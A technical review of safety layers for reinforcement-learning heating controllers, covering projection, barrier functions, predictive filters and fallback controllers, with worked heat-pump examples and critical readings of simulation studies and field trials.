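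The designer has to be able to write each limit as a formula in terms of the command. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) uses the name "safety layer" only for this design. According to the review, the original version replaced each limit with a straight-line approximation and assumed that only one limit applied at a time, and both simplifications can fail in complex systems. The straight line is exact for the example room, but the heat that a real heat pump delivers also depends on the water and outdoor temperatures.

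Equipment limits can also leave gaps in the range of allowed commands. If the heat pump cannot run below 20% of its capacity, it can supply either 0 kW or anything from 1.6 to 8 kW. The smallest correction in the example is then 1.6 kW instead of 0.1 kW. With several such machines, the layer has to search through combinations of on and off, which an ordinary quadratic program cannot do.

A projection layer can run more often than the controller it corrects. In the home energy system of *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024), the controllers chose set points every 15 minutes and the layer compared them with new measurements every 5 seconds. Engineers can also build the projection into the neural network itself, as in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021), so that training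 accounts for the corrections.

Rate limits are easy to add to the formula but hard to satisfy one step at a time. Suppose the example heat pump may change its output by at most 2 kW per hour. The layer adds this line:

q_previous − 2 ≤ q ≤ q_previous + 2

It is −5 °C outside, the room is at 20.6 °C and the pump is off. Leaving it off for another hour passes the check, because the room will still be at 20.09 °C. An hour later the pump can supply only 2 kW, and the room falls to 19.79 °C. To avoid this, the layer has to start raising the output before the room drops below 20.41 °C. The home energy system's layer enforced only the electrical balance and the limit on the grid connection, and left out rate limits and minimum running times.

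### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives the layer some foresight by limiting how fast the system may approach a limit. The function h measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the example room, h = T − 20. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, use this condition at each step:

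h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

The designer chooses η, the largest fraction of the margin that may be lost in one step, between 0 and 1. At 20.5 °C the margin is 0.5 K. With η = 1 the margin may shrink to zero in one hour, which is the same as the one-step check, and the correction is 0.1 kW. With η = 0.5 the room must still be at least 20.25 °C after an hour, which requires a correction of 2.6 kW. With η = 0 the room must not cool at all, and the correction is 5.1 kW. The layer finds the smallest correction by solving a quadratic program like the one above, with the barrier condition in place of the temperature limit.

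If every state inside the limit has an available action that meets the condition, the safety layer can choose that action, and a system that starts inside the limit stays inside. The designer has to show that such an action always exists before calling h a barrier function. In the example room, the condition is hardest to meet at exactly 20 °C, where the margin is zero and the heat pump has to replace all the heat the room loses. When it is −20 °C outside, this takes the heat pump's full 8 kW. The function T − 20 is therefore a valid barrier function in weather down to −20 °C, but in colder weather it no longer guarantees that the room stays at or above 20 °C.

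Other barrier functions would work in colder weather, but *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) explains that for complex systems it is difficult to find one that permits most of the safe states. A function that permits too few of them makes the layer intervene needlessly.

One way around the difficulty is to compute the margin by simulation. The designer picks a backup controller, such as "run at full power", and the layer simulates running it for the next few hours. The new margin is the smallest margin in that simulation. He and colleagues point out that the backup controller never has to run in reality. The layer uses it only to calculate which of the learned controller's actions are safe.

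### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter lets an action through only if it can find a complete plan that begins with that action and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the method. For the example room and a plan of N hours, the filter solves:

minimise |q₀ − q_learned|

subject to, for every hour i of the plan:

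- Tᵢ₊₁ = 0.98 × Tᵢ + 0.02 × T_out,ᵢ + 0.1 × qᵢ
- Tᵢ ≥ 20 and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 8
- T_N lies in the terminal safe set

The terminal safe set is a group of states from which a known, simple controller can keep the system within all its limits indefinitely. The filter works like MPC, except that it looks for the workable plan whose first step is closest to the learned controller's proposal, rather than the cheapest plan. The steps after the first serve as a backup plan.

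A cold spell shows the difference from a one-step check. It is again −5 °C outside and 20.5 °C inside, and the learned controller proposes switching off, but the forecast is for ten hours at −21 °C starting in an hour. Holding the room at 20 °C would then take 8.2 kW, which is more than the heat pump can supply. At full power the room would drift towards 19 °C, the temperature at which it loses exactly 8 kW, and would cover 2% of the remaining distance each hour. To be at 20 °C after ten hours, it must start the spell at

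19 + 1 ÷ 0.98¹⁰ = 20.22 °C

The one-step check covers only the next hour and adds 0.1 kW of heating. The predictive filter calculates that no plan starting with less than 2.34 kW would keep the temperature within limits throughout the cold spell.

| | One-step check | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the last mild hour | 0.10 kW | 2.34 kW |
| Room when the cold spell begins | 20.00 °C | 20.22 °C |
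| After five hours at full power | 19.90 °C | 20.11 °C |
| After ten hours at full power | 19.82 °C | 20.00 °C |
| Violation over the spell | 1.04 K h | 0 K h |

The violation under the one-step check is small, but the controller cannot prevent it once the spell begins. A cautious barrier condition does not prevent a violation either. With η = 0.5, the room would start the spell at 20.25 °C, which is warm enough, but the condition lets the learned controller cool it to 20.13 °C in the first hour. The room needs to be at 20.20 °C at that point to get through the other nine hours without a violation.

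The guarantee depends on the backup plan. If the model is exact, the rest of a plan found this hour will still work next hour. If the filter cannot find a new full-length plan next hour, it shortens the horizon by one hour and solves the problem again, and the rest of the old plan is always a solution to this shorter problem. If the filter still has no new full-length plan when the old one runs out, the room is in the terminal safe set and the simple controller takes over. The guarantee therefore requires the designer to know the model, the terminal set and its controller, and the system to start in a state from which a plan exists.

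The right terminal set for a heated room depends on the weather when the plan ends. In mild weather, any temperature in the comfort band at or above 20 °C will do, because a controller can hold it by replacing the lost heat. During the cold spell, no temperature is safe indefinitely. Suppose the designer nevertheless accepts any final temperature of 20 °C or more and plans only six hours ahead. An hour before the spell, the plan covers only five of the spell's ten hours, so the filter lets the room enter the spell at 20.11 °C. An hour later, the plan must cover six cold hours, which requires a starting temperature of 20.13 °C, so no safe plan exists.

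The plan also has to cover the heating before the cold spell. If it is −5 °C outside beforehand, the pump can warm the room from 20 °C to 20.22 °C in one hour. At −19 °C, the pump would have little power to spare and would need 13 hours at full output, so the filter would have to plan at least 23 hours ahead. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with moving obstacles, which make the safe end points change over time. They know of no straightforward way to extend the guarantee to such obstacles.

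Wabersich and Zeilinger also extend the filter to inexact models. The plan must then stay within limits that tighten with each step, to leave room for errors. In their simulated pendulum example, the limits had shrunk to about 62% of their original size by the end of a 20-step plan. By their theorem, for any such tightening, the filter keeps the system within its original limits with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough.

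The same kind of filter can protect different limits. The filter in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) ensures that a heat pump fulfils the grid operator's requests to change its consumption, while comfort remains part of the learned controller's reward.

### Replacement by a fallback controller

A layer can also discard an unsafe action completely and use one from a trusted controller. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, developed two versions for sites that combine boilers, heat pumps and storage. Their SafeFallback algorithm works as follows:

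1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The layer evaluates the constraint functions, which state whether the action satisfies each limit in the current state.
3. If the action satisfies all of them, the layer carries it out. If not, it carries out the action of a fallback controller, such as a fixed order of priority for the boilers and heat pumps.
4. The learner records the action that the layer carried out and the resulting reward. If the layer rejected the proposal, the learner also records the proposal with an additional penalty.

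The second version, GiveSafe, returns each rejected action to the learner with a penalty and requests another until one passes. It has no fallback controller.

Neither version solves an optimisation problem, so the constraint functions can take any form, including ones with gaps or sudden jumps. The drawback is a larger intervention. If the fallback for the example room is "full power below 21 °C", it supplies 8 kW when 0.1 kW would have been enough, and the room ends the hour at 20.79 °C.

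Ceusters and colleagues say both algorithms guarantee that hard constraints are met during and after training. For SafeFallback, this holds only if the fallback controller's action meets the constraints, because the algorithm does not check it. GiveSafe can meet them only if an allowed action exists. Its loop has no limit on the number of attempts, so it never ends when no action is allowed, as when the room is at 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is −21 °C. It would also never end if a network that was no longer training or exploring returned the same rejected action every time.

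A safety layer is safer if it specifies what to do when every action fails its check. The layer in *Reinforcement Learning with Dual Safety Policies for Energy Savings* (2023) judges actions with a learned classifier and applies maximum system power if they all fail. This is a reasonable default against cold, but it could exceed an upper limit, such as the maximum temperature of a heated floor.

All layers that correct actions after the controller proposes them affect what it learns. If training credits the proposed action with the corrected action's reward, it does not discourage unsafe proposals. A penalty for each intervention does, and it improved training in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, where replacement also did better on average than projection or masking. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with penalties, the trained controller may propose unsafe actions, so the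 layer must remain after training.

### When no action is allowed

All five designs can face an infeasible situation, in which no action keeps the room within its temperature limit. When it is −21 °C outside and 20 °C inside, for example, the room cools to 19.98 °C even at full power. If the layer treats the limit as hard, its optimisation problem then has no solution, and the software returns an error instead of a command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that a predictive filter is therefore liable to fail when it is most needed, and that even a slight departure from the design assumptions can cause this.

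The usual remedy is a slack variable, an amount s by which the layer may break the limit at a cost. The one-step problem becomes:

minimise |q − q_learned| + w × s

subject to: 0.98 × T + 0.02 × T_out + 0.1 × q ≥ 20 − s, with s ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 8

This problem always has a solution. In the opening example at −5 °C, each extra kilowatt removes 0.1 K of slack, so removing 1 K takes 10 kW. The layer makes the full correction of 0.1 kW, which brings s to zero, if w is above 10, and makes no correction if w is below 10.

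Liebeskind and colleagues relied on the same property, known as an exact penalty, for their hard version of MPC. When the penalty weight is above the threshold, the problem with slack has the same solution as the problem with a hard limit, as long as the limit can be kept. If it cannot, the solution approaches the smallest possible violation as the weight grows. The penalty has to be proportional to the slack. If the layer penalized the square of the slack instead, even a weight of 1,000 would leave half of the 0.01 K shortfall uncorrected.

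Slack also changes the limit that the layer guarantees. Cheng and colleagues include it in their barrier condition with a weight of around 10¹², and prove that if the slack never exceeds ε, the system stays where h ≥ −ε ÷ η. In the example room when it is −21 °C outside, with η = 0.5, the slack at exactly 20 °C is 0.02 K, which would put the new limit at 19.96 °C. But the proof requires the slack to stay at or below ε throughout the enlarged range, and at 19.96 °C the layer already needs 0.039 K of slack. The smallest ε that meets this requirement is 0.5 K, which puts the guaranteed limit at 19 °C, the temperature at which full power balances the heat loss. The large weight makes the layer use all the available heat, but it doesn't increase the heat pump's capacity.

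A predictive filter can avoid trading comfort against closeness to the learned controller's proposed action. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a filter that first ignores the proposal and computes the smallest slack, the amount by which a plan exceeds the limits, that any plan could achieve. It then fixes that slack and picks the plan whose first step is closest to the proposal. When the limits can be kept, the slack is zero and the filter gives the same result as the original one.

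This alone does not ensure that the system recovers. A plan may include a violation three hours ahead, and the plan made an hour later may include the same total violation, because nothing forces it to shrink. They therefore make the limit slightly stricter with each step of the plan, for example 20 °C now, 20.02 °C in an hour and 20.04 °C in two. As the time of a planned violation approaches, the limit for that time loosens and the slack falls. They also add a barrier function on the final state, and prove that the system then returns to the set of safe states if it starts close enough to that set and the model is correct. A heating system also needs spare power to recover. The example room at 19.82 °C would be back above 20 °C within an hour of the weather returning to −5 °C, but could not recover while it was −21 °C outside.

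With slack, the layer keeps a "hard" limit only when it can. In ordinary weather the slack is zero, and the weight has no effect as long as it is above the threshold. When no action can satisfy every limit, the weights determine which limits the layer violates and by how much. The limits then act as soft constraints, and this happens in the coldest hours, when the consequences are most serious.

The choice of weights matters most when there is too little heat to meet every limit. Suppose the example heat pump must also supply 1 kW to keep a 200-litre hot-water tank at 60 °C to control *Legionella*. At −21 °C the room and tank together need 9.2 kW, but the pump can supply only 8 kW. Withholding 1 kW for an hour cools the room by an extra 0.1 K but cools the tank by 4.3 K. If the layer penalises a kelvin of slack equally for both, it heats the tank. If the designer has made the comfort limit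 "hard" by giving it a weight 50 times larger, the layer heats the room and lets the tank fall to 55.7 °C within the hour. To prevent this, the designer can allow slack only on the room temperature, or have the layer minimise the violation of the most important limit before it considers comfort.

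## Do safety layers work in simulated buildings?

In simulation, safety layers have worked best on limits that can be checked with a few measurements and simple arithmetic, such as an energy budget. Layers that protect comfort have greatly reduced violations, but the best result comes from a test in which the layer and the simulated house used the same model. In several studies, it is also unclear how much of the result came from the learned controller and how much from the layer.

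### A layer for the grid operator's energy budget

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) simulated a bedroom in a Swiss research building, where a valve controls the flow of warm water to ceiling panels. Every morning at 8:00, the grid operator sends a request with a time window and a flexibility factor. A factor of 0.7 means the room should use 30% less energy than usual in that window, and a factor of 1.3 means it should use 30% more. The safety layer enforces only this request, not the comfort band of 23.5 to 25 °C, so enforcing the request correctly can make the room colder.

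At each 15-minute step, the layer divides the energy left in the budget by the time left in the window:

u₁ = (E_BAU − E_used) ÷ time left

u_max = u₁ × (1 + τ), but at most 1

u_min = u₁ × (1 − τ), but at least 0

E_BAU is the "business as usual" energy, which the room would have used without a request, and u is the valve opening from 0 to 1. If the operator wants less consumption, the layer carries out the learned controller's proposal or u_max, whichever is smaller. If the operator wants more, it carries out the proposal or u_min, whichever is larger. The tolerance τ depends on the room and the price:

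τ = τ_base × (0.5 × coldness + 0.5 × cheapness)^1.5

Coldness and cheapness are scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and the layer gives the controller more freedom when the room is cold or electricity is cheap. The factor τ_base shrinks as the window goes on.

Jüni and colleagues simulated four controllers for a month:

| Controller | Discomfort (K h) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | 97.12 | 134.62 | 40.75 |
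| RL, no requests | 75.62 | 67.95 | 21.41 |
| RL, with requests | 100.56 | 63.68 | 18.07 |
| RL, with requests and safety layer | 103.56 | 69.02 | 19.42 |

With the layer, RL used about half as much energy as the baseline and caused 7% more discomfort. Adding the layer increased discomfort by 3 K h, energy use by 8% and cost by 7%. In this table, RL with the layer did better than RL alone only on cost, and only when compared with the learner that received no requests, although the paper's abstract reports that the layer improved both energy and cost.

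The saving of about 50% also has little to do with the layer, since the learner without requests or a layer saved just as much. The baseline opens the valve when the room is below 23.5 °C and closes it when the room is above 25 °C, so the temperature has to leave this band before the baseline reacts. It then heats the room through the whole band each time. The learner kept the room near the lower edge, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

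The results were better in a three-day test, where the controller with the safety layer cut cost by 64.5% and discomfort by 45.5% relative to the baseline. The paper's discussion relies on this test when it describes RL as more comfortable than the baseline even under requests, but the monthly figures contradict that claim. Jüni and colleagues link the extra discomfort over the month to requests that arrived in extreme weather, and suggest that operators should perhaps not send requests then. The monthly figures are the better guide because a three-day test can easily miss such weather.

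### Does the formula guarantee compliance?

Jüni and colleagues state that the layer guarantees full compliance with the operator's requests. The monthly table has no column for compliance, so the only support for this claim is the formula and plots of the three-day test, where the layer enforced requests that the learner alone would have violated.

As printed, the formula does not guarantee compliance, because it leaves out the flexibility factor. Suppose a room normally uses 10 kWh in a ten-hour window and the operator asks for a factor of 0.7, which means a limit of 7 kWh. The layer calculates the budget from the full 10 kWh, so a controller that uses 1 kWh every hour passes each check and ends the window with no reduction. This may be a misprint, since the learner's penalty for non-compliance also omits the factor, and E_BAU may stand for a budget that the software has already scaled.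 The printed reward function also has a sign error that would reward the learner for discomfort, but the results suggest that the learner was not trained on that version.

Even with the budget corrected to 7 kWh, the tolerance can let the total exceed it. The layer recalculates the allowance every 15 minutes, so it can correct an early excess, but not one in the last step. If 0.175 kWh remains for the last 15 minutes and τ is 10%, the layer allows about 0.193 kWh, and the total ends 0.25% over the budget. The coldness and cheapness scores never reach zero, so the tolerance reaches zero only if τ_base does. The paper says that τ_base tightens towards the end of the window, but not that it reaches zero.

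If it does reach zero, the layer can always enforce a request to use less, because it can close the valve. But a request to use more can be impossible to meet. For example, a room that normally needs the valve 80% open throughout the window would need it 104% open to use 30% more energy.

The authors call the layer model-free, and the cap does work without a model of how the room warms and cools. But E_BAU is an estimate that a simulator produces by running the learned controller without requests on historical data. Nobody can measure what the room would really have used, so full compliance would mean compliance with a simulated figure.

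### Layers that predict the building

Other designs put a model inside the layer. *Reinforcement learning for an enhanced energy flexibility controller incorporating predictive safety filter* (Paesschesoone, Kayedpour and colleagues, 2024) combined RL with a predictive safety filter whose model came from data. A second module detected lasting changes in the environment and retrained the controller. The combination reduced energy costs by 9.3% on a grid-connected system with solar panels, a battery and an electrical load, and Paesschesoone and colleagues describe its safety as absolute. A battery is an easier case than a room, though, because its charge follows closely from the power going in and out. Jüni and colleagues also describe a 2025 design by Wang, Wang and colleagues, in which an MPC-based layer uses an approximate building model to correct states that might be unsafe. Jüni and colleagues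 object to both designs because someone has to identify a model for every new building.

In *Online Comfort-Constrained HVAC Control via Feature Transfer*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) addressed that objection with a layer that improves its model as it runs. They used 870 RL controllers, trained in a simulated five-zone building, to control a simulated 15-zone office in 19 US climates in January and July. The layer had no access to the controllers' internals and adjusted only the dampers that regulate airflow.

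The layer starts with 14 days of data recorded under the office's default controller. It keeps every model that could have produced those data, given an assumed maximum disturbance W, such as unexpected heat from sunshine. Each new measurement rules out more models. The layer picks one of the remaining models, which may still be wrong, and solves:

minimise λ × (a − a_learned)² + η₁ × s₁² + η₂ × s₂²

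subject to: T_min + k − s₁ ≤ predicted temperature ≤ T_max − k + s₂

Here, a is the damper command, s₁ and s₂ are slack variables, and k is a safety margin slightly larger than W. The weights λ, η₁ and η₂ set how much comfort the layer gives up to stay close to the learned controller's energy-saving proposal.

Compared with the most energy-efficient alternative, the layer reduced violations by 81% and used 11% more energy. Compared with the alternative that had the fewest violations, it reduced them by 59% and used 8% more energy. Two of the alternatives also had projection layers, so having a layer does not by itself explain the improvement. Yu and colleagues also prove that the number of violations is finite, even under the worst disturbances that W allows. This is weaker than a guarantee of no violations, and because the slack is squared, small violations are penalized only lightly.

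Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did keep a simulated house strictly between 18 and 22 °C while cooling it. Their layer allows only those cooling levels at which the house would eventually settle inside the band. The same rule in the example room shows why this works. At 0 °C outside, 4 kW of heat would settle the room at 20 °C and 4.8 kW would settle it at 24 °C. The room's equation can be rewritten as:

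next temperature = 0.98 × temperature + 0.02 × settling temperature

The next temperature always lies between the two values on the right, so if both are inside a band of 20 to 24 °C, the room stays in it.

The rule lets the learned controller choose within a range of only 0.8 kW out of the heat pump's 8 kW, so the controller cannot heat the room quickly before a cold spell or while electricity is cheap. The test was also easy, because the layer used exactly the same thermal parameters as the simulated house. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the precise temperature control depended on this.

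Even crude rules can improve comfort. *Action Masking for Safer Model-Free Building Energy Management* describes a mask that switches the cooling off from 22:00 to 5:00, keeps it on above 26.5 °C, and prevents the controller from charging a full battery or discharging an empty one. Without the mask, RL cost less than a rule-based controller but was significantly less comfortable. With the mask, it matched the rule-based controller's comfort and still cost less. As listed, the two cooling rules conflict on a hot night, so the designer must decide which takes priority.

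### Learning set points instead of commands

A designer can also keep the ordinary controller and let the learned controller change only the temperature target. The ordinary controller isn't strictly a safety layer, because it doesn't check the learned controller's actions. But it limits the harm from a bad decision, because the worst the learned controller can do is set the wrong target, and a fixed range can limit how far off that target is.

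*Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025) compares the two arrangements in two BOPTEST buildings, including the Brussels house. The researchers trained three RL algorithms to choose set points and the same three to control the equipment directly, then tested them against a PI controller over 14 days.

| | Learner chooses set points | Learner drives the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in discomfort | more than 99% | more than 80% |
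| Increase in energy cost | 4.8 to 5.0% | 1.8 to 3.2% |

Learners that chose set points also needed 48 to 79% fewer training steps, and their equipment commands varied 38% less. They did not have to learn how to hold a steady temperature, because the PI loop already did that. Much of the improvement in comfort probably came from timing, because a learner can raise the set point before the comfort band changes, whereas the PI controller that Liebeskind and colleagues tested reacted only afterwards.

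Neither arrangement saved money compared with the PI controller. The electricity price was constant, which removed one of the main reasons to install a learned controller. With a variable price, letting the learned controller drive the heat pump directly might be worth more, because it could decide exactly when the pump runs.

### Can a layer hide a bad controller?

Good results with a safety layer in place do not show that the learned controller itself is good. Suppose it is 0 °C outside, the example room is at 20 °C, and the controller always proposes switching the heating off. A projection layer raises every proposal to 4 kW, which keeps the room at exactly 20 °C. The controller scores perfectly on the usual measures, because there are no violations and no controller that respects the limit could use less energy. If the layer fails, the room drops to 12.3 °C after a day.

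In simulations, Ceusters and colleagues found that their safety layers enforced the hard constraints even when random policies chose the actions. Huo and colleagues trained a controller in a simulated house with the safety layer in place and penalized it for every correction, but the trained controller still proposed actions far outside the limits.

*Who Earns the Safety?* (Yifan Wang, 2027) proposed a way to separate the controller's contribution from the layer's. The test records the violation that a model predicts for the original proposal, the violation after correction, and the size of each correction. It then repeats the runs with part of the protection switched off. For the controller that always proposes zero, the predicted violation before correction would be 0.4 K and the correction would be 4 kW in every hour, immediately showing that the controller relies on the layer.

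Wang applied the test in two BOPTEST buildings, using two safety layers in sequence. A control barrier function first corrects the action to protect comfort. A guard then moves it towards actions found in past safe operation and blocks combinations of commands that make no physical sense. The learned controllers were a large neural network, a small one, and a model the same size as the small one, built around a quantum circuit. Wang trained two versions of each. The first mainly imitated recorded safe actions. The second also had a budget for corrections by the barrier layer, enforced by a multiplier like the λ of the Lagrangian method.

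| Controller | Violation before correction | Violation after correction | Barrier correction | Guard correction | Discomfort (K) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.528 | 499.0 |
| Large network, imitation | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.504 | 0.100 | 616.8 |
| Large network, budget | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 586.4 |
| Small network, imitation | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.340 | 0.100 | 616.2 |
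| Small network, budget | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.121 | 0.138 | 0.591 | 560.9 |
| Quantum circuit, imitation | 0.048 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.189 | 0.525 | 537.9 |
| Quantum circuit, budget | 0.043 | 0.305 | 0.138 | 0.123 | 0.514 | 588.7 |

Correction reduced the rule-based controller's violation by more than half, which is the masking Wang was looking for. For all six learned controllers, however, the violation was 1.4 to 7 times as high after correction as before. A safety layer should reduce violations, and the paper does not explain the increase.

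The guard may be responsible. It acts after the barrier layer and compares actions with past ones instead of predicting temperatures, so it could undo a useful correction made by that layer. The rule-based controller supports this explanation, because the guard never changed that controller's actions and no other controller's violation fell. The sizes of the guard's corrections fit the explanation less well. Among the other controllers, the guard intervened most with the large imitating network, whose violation rose by only 0.015 K, and least with the quantum circuit trained under a budget, whose violation rose by 0.262 K. If the guard is the cause, the direction of its corrections must matter much more than their size.

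It is also possible that the two columns measure different things. The paper defines both as predictions for the next 15 minutes from the same starting point. In the example room, full power and no heat lead to temperatures only 0.2 K apart after 15 minutes. An average increase of 0.31 K, as for the small network with a budget, is therefore hard to produce in one step, although the air in a real building can respond faster. The violation after correction is also between half and two thirds of the measured discomfort in every row, while the violation before correction shows no such pattern. That would make sense if the after-correction figure came from the simulated building's actual temperatures. The gap would then partly reflect errors in the prediction model, and the learned controllers' proposals would be less safe than they appear. Running both actions in the simulator from the same saved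 state would settle the question.

The budget for corrections reduced the total correction for all three types of controller, but discomfort more than doubled for the large network and rose almost sixfold for the small one. A controller that the layer rarely corrects is not necessarily a good one. For the quantum circuit, comfort improved very slightly and energy use rose by 9%. Wang calls the increase statistically insignificant, but with a p-value of 0.06 it may well be real. With the budget, the quantum circuit was about as comfortable as the rule-based controller and used 18% more energy.

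With the guard off, the budget had a larger effect on the quantum circuit, lowering its violation before correction by 0.333 K compared with the imitating version. Wang concludes that this controller had learned to be safe by itself, but the barrier layer was still active in these runs, so they do not show what the controller would do alone. The large network trained under a budget depended heavily on the guard. Without it, the network's energy use reached 2.6 million kWh in single-day runs, more than any building's equipment could draw. Its training had included a learned estimate of energy use, and had led the network to commands for which that estimate was badly wrong.

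The study is a preprint by a single author and needs repeating. Wang tested each controller in 60 one-day runs, but these came from two buildings, two heating periods and three price profiles, repeated with five random seeds. The very small p-values for the main differences therefore rest on only four combinations of building and weather. The strongest evidence that restricting actions can mask differences between controllers comes from the Brussels house. Wang left it out of the main table because every controller produced the same trajectory there once its actions were restricted to the recorded safe range.

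### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

Engineers can train the controller with the layer in place or add the layer to a finished controller, as Yu and colleagues did. Adding it later is simpler, but it puts the controller in situations it did not encounter in training. For example, a controller trained alone might let the room cool to 19 °C overnight and reheat it before morning. If the added layer keeps the room at 20 °C, the controller may never have learned what to do at that temperature in the middle of the night.

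The most direct comparison comes from small drones. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO controllers to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and angle. They trained some without a safety filter, with or without a penalty for breaking the limits. They trained others with a predictive safety filter, starting each run from a state the filter could handle and applying a penalty proportional to the square of each correction the filter made. They then tested every controller with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

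| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Alone, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| With filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| With filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
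| With filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter after training lowered the first controller's score by 10%. Training with the filter recovered up to 63% of that loss, and training without it but with a well-chosen violation penalty recovered 46%. The two scores differ by about 2%, which is small compared with the variation between runs. On a real drone, training with the filter gave a score 20% higher than training with neither the filter nor a penalty, and about 1% higher than training with only the penalty.

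The filter made a bigger difference to how smoothly the drone flew. A controller that does not account for the filter may keep steering towards a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which the researchers call chattering. In simulation, training with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 more than halved how fast the commands changed, compared with training without either, but each training step took about five times as long. In a heating system, the equivalent of chattering would be frequent changes in compressor output, or extra starts, so the smoother control might carry over.

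A controller can become dependent on the filter. With a correction penalty of 0.1 or 1, the controllers flew well with the filter and failed almost completely without it. With a penalty of 10, the average score was the same either way, though it varied much more between runs without the filter. Every controller broke the limits when the filter was off, so even those that scored well without it still needed it. The designer again has to choose a weight, this time by deciding how much performance to give up so that the controller still works reasonably well if the filter fails.

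Theory also supports training with the layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that it need not limit the performance the controller eventually reaches. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a controller through a learned filter, contains a similar result but states that it holds only for a perfect filter, such as an exact projection onto the full set of safe actions. A learned filter only approximates that set, so the result does not cover the controller that *FAITH* trains. It also would not cover the settling-temperature rule in the example room, which forbids some safe actions, such as heating at full power before a cold spell. A controller trained under that rule could do no better than the best behaviour the rule permits.

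The layer also has to stay the same after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics study, calls this critical to its method, because the controller learns to avoid unnecessary corrections by one particular filter. So a heating controller trained with one layer may need retraining if engineers tighten that layer's limits or replace its model.

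## What has protected real buildings run by learned controllers?

Ordinary engineering has provided most of the protection. In the published trials, the learned controller could usually change only a few set points or a valve, and the building's existing controls kept running underneath it. In several trials, a simple controller took over if the learned one failed. The trials rarely used the shields, barrier functions and predictive filters that researchers have tested in simulation. Much of the best-documented experience comes from cooling, where the equipment and the dangers differ from those of heating.

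### How much field experience there is

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed every peer-reviewed field trial they knew of. They found 104 papers, 24 on homes and 80 on commercial buildings, reporting 206 tests in total. Field trials make up only 4% of the 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for heating, ventilation and cooling. The count includes MPC, which need not involve learning, so even fewer trials used learned controllers.

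According to the review, 71% of the trials used methods that may give unreliable savings figures. In the rest, the average cost saving, weighted by experiment length, was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. The review's headline figures include no count of safeguards or failures. The closest figure is that only 13 of the 104 papers report what it cost to install, run and maintain the controller, or discuss related difficulties. The other 91 therefore probably contain little about how often engineers had to step in.

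Reinforcement learning (RL) has been tested very little in homes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found four earlier trials, which lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days. Two, totalling 35 days, tested heating, both in a demonstration building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Their own trial added 30 days in an ordinary occupied house. A failure that happens once in ten years on average would have had about a 2% chance of occurring during the combined 65 days.

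### A set-point floor in an occupied house

The detached house in West Lafayette, Indiana, dates from the 1920s, has an area of 208 m², and is heated by an air-to-air heat pump with electric backup. Mulayim and colleagues ran an RL controller there from 23 January to 23 February 2025. They compared it with an MPC controller from early 2023 and with the thermostat alone, following the occupants' settings, in the winter of 2022–23. The occupants wanted 20 °C during the day and 18 °C from midnight to 6:00.

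| | Thermostat alone | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first pair of savings run from 4.4 to 30.9% for MPC and from 2.6 to 38.4% for RL. They overlap almost completely, so the trial is not evidence that RL saved more. The last row excludes the energy saved by keeping the house cooler, which cuts RL's saving by more than half. The comparison also spans two winters, and the adjustment covers temperature but not changes in how the occupants lived.

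The RL controller could send only a temperature target to the thermostat, once an hour and in half-degree steps. The manufacturer's controls ran the compressor and fan. A fixed rule blocked any target below 17 °C, and the thermostat's own software set further limits. Before letting the RL controller learn in the house, the researchers trained it to imitate the previous controller, to keep its first decisions reasonable.

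This did not prevent discomfort. On the second day an occupant complained that the house was cold, and two more complaints followed in mid-February. In both later cases the room was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time, so a layer that enforced their schedule would have changed nothing. The 17 °C floor was meant to prevent dangerous cold, and the paper does not report how often it changed a target.

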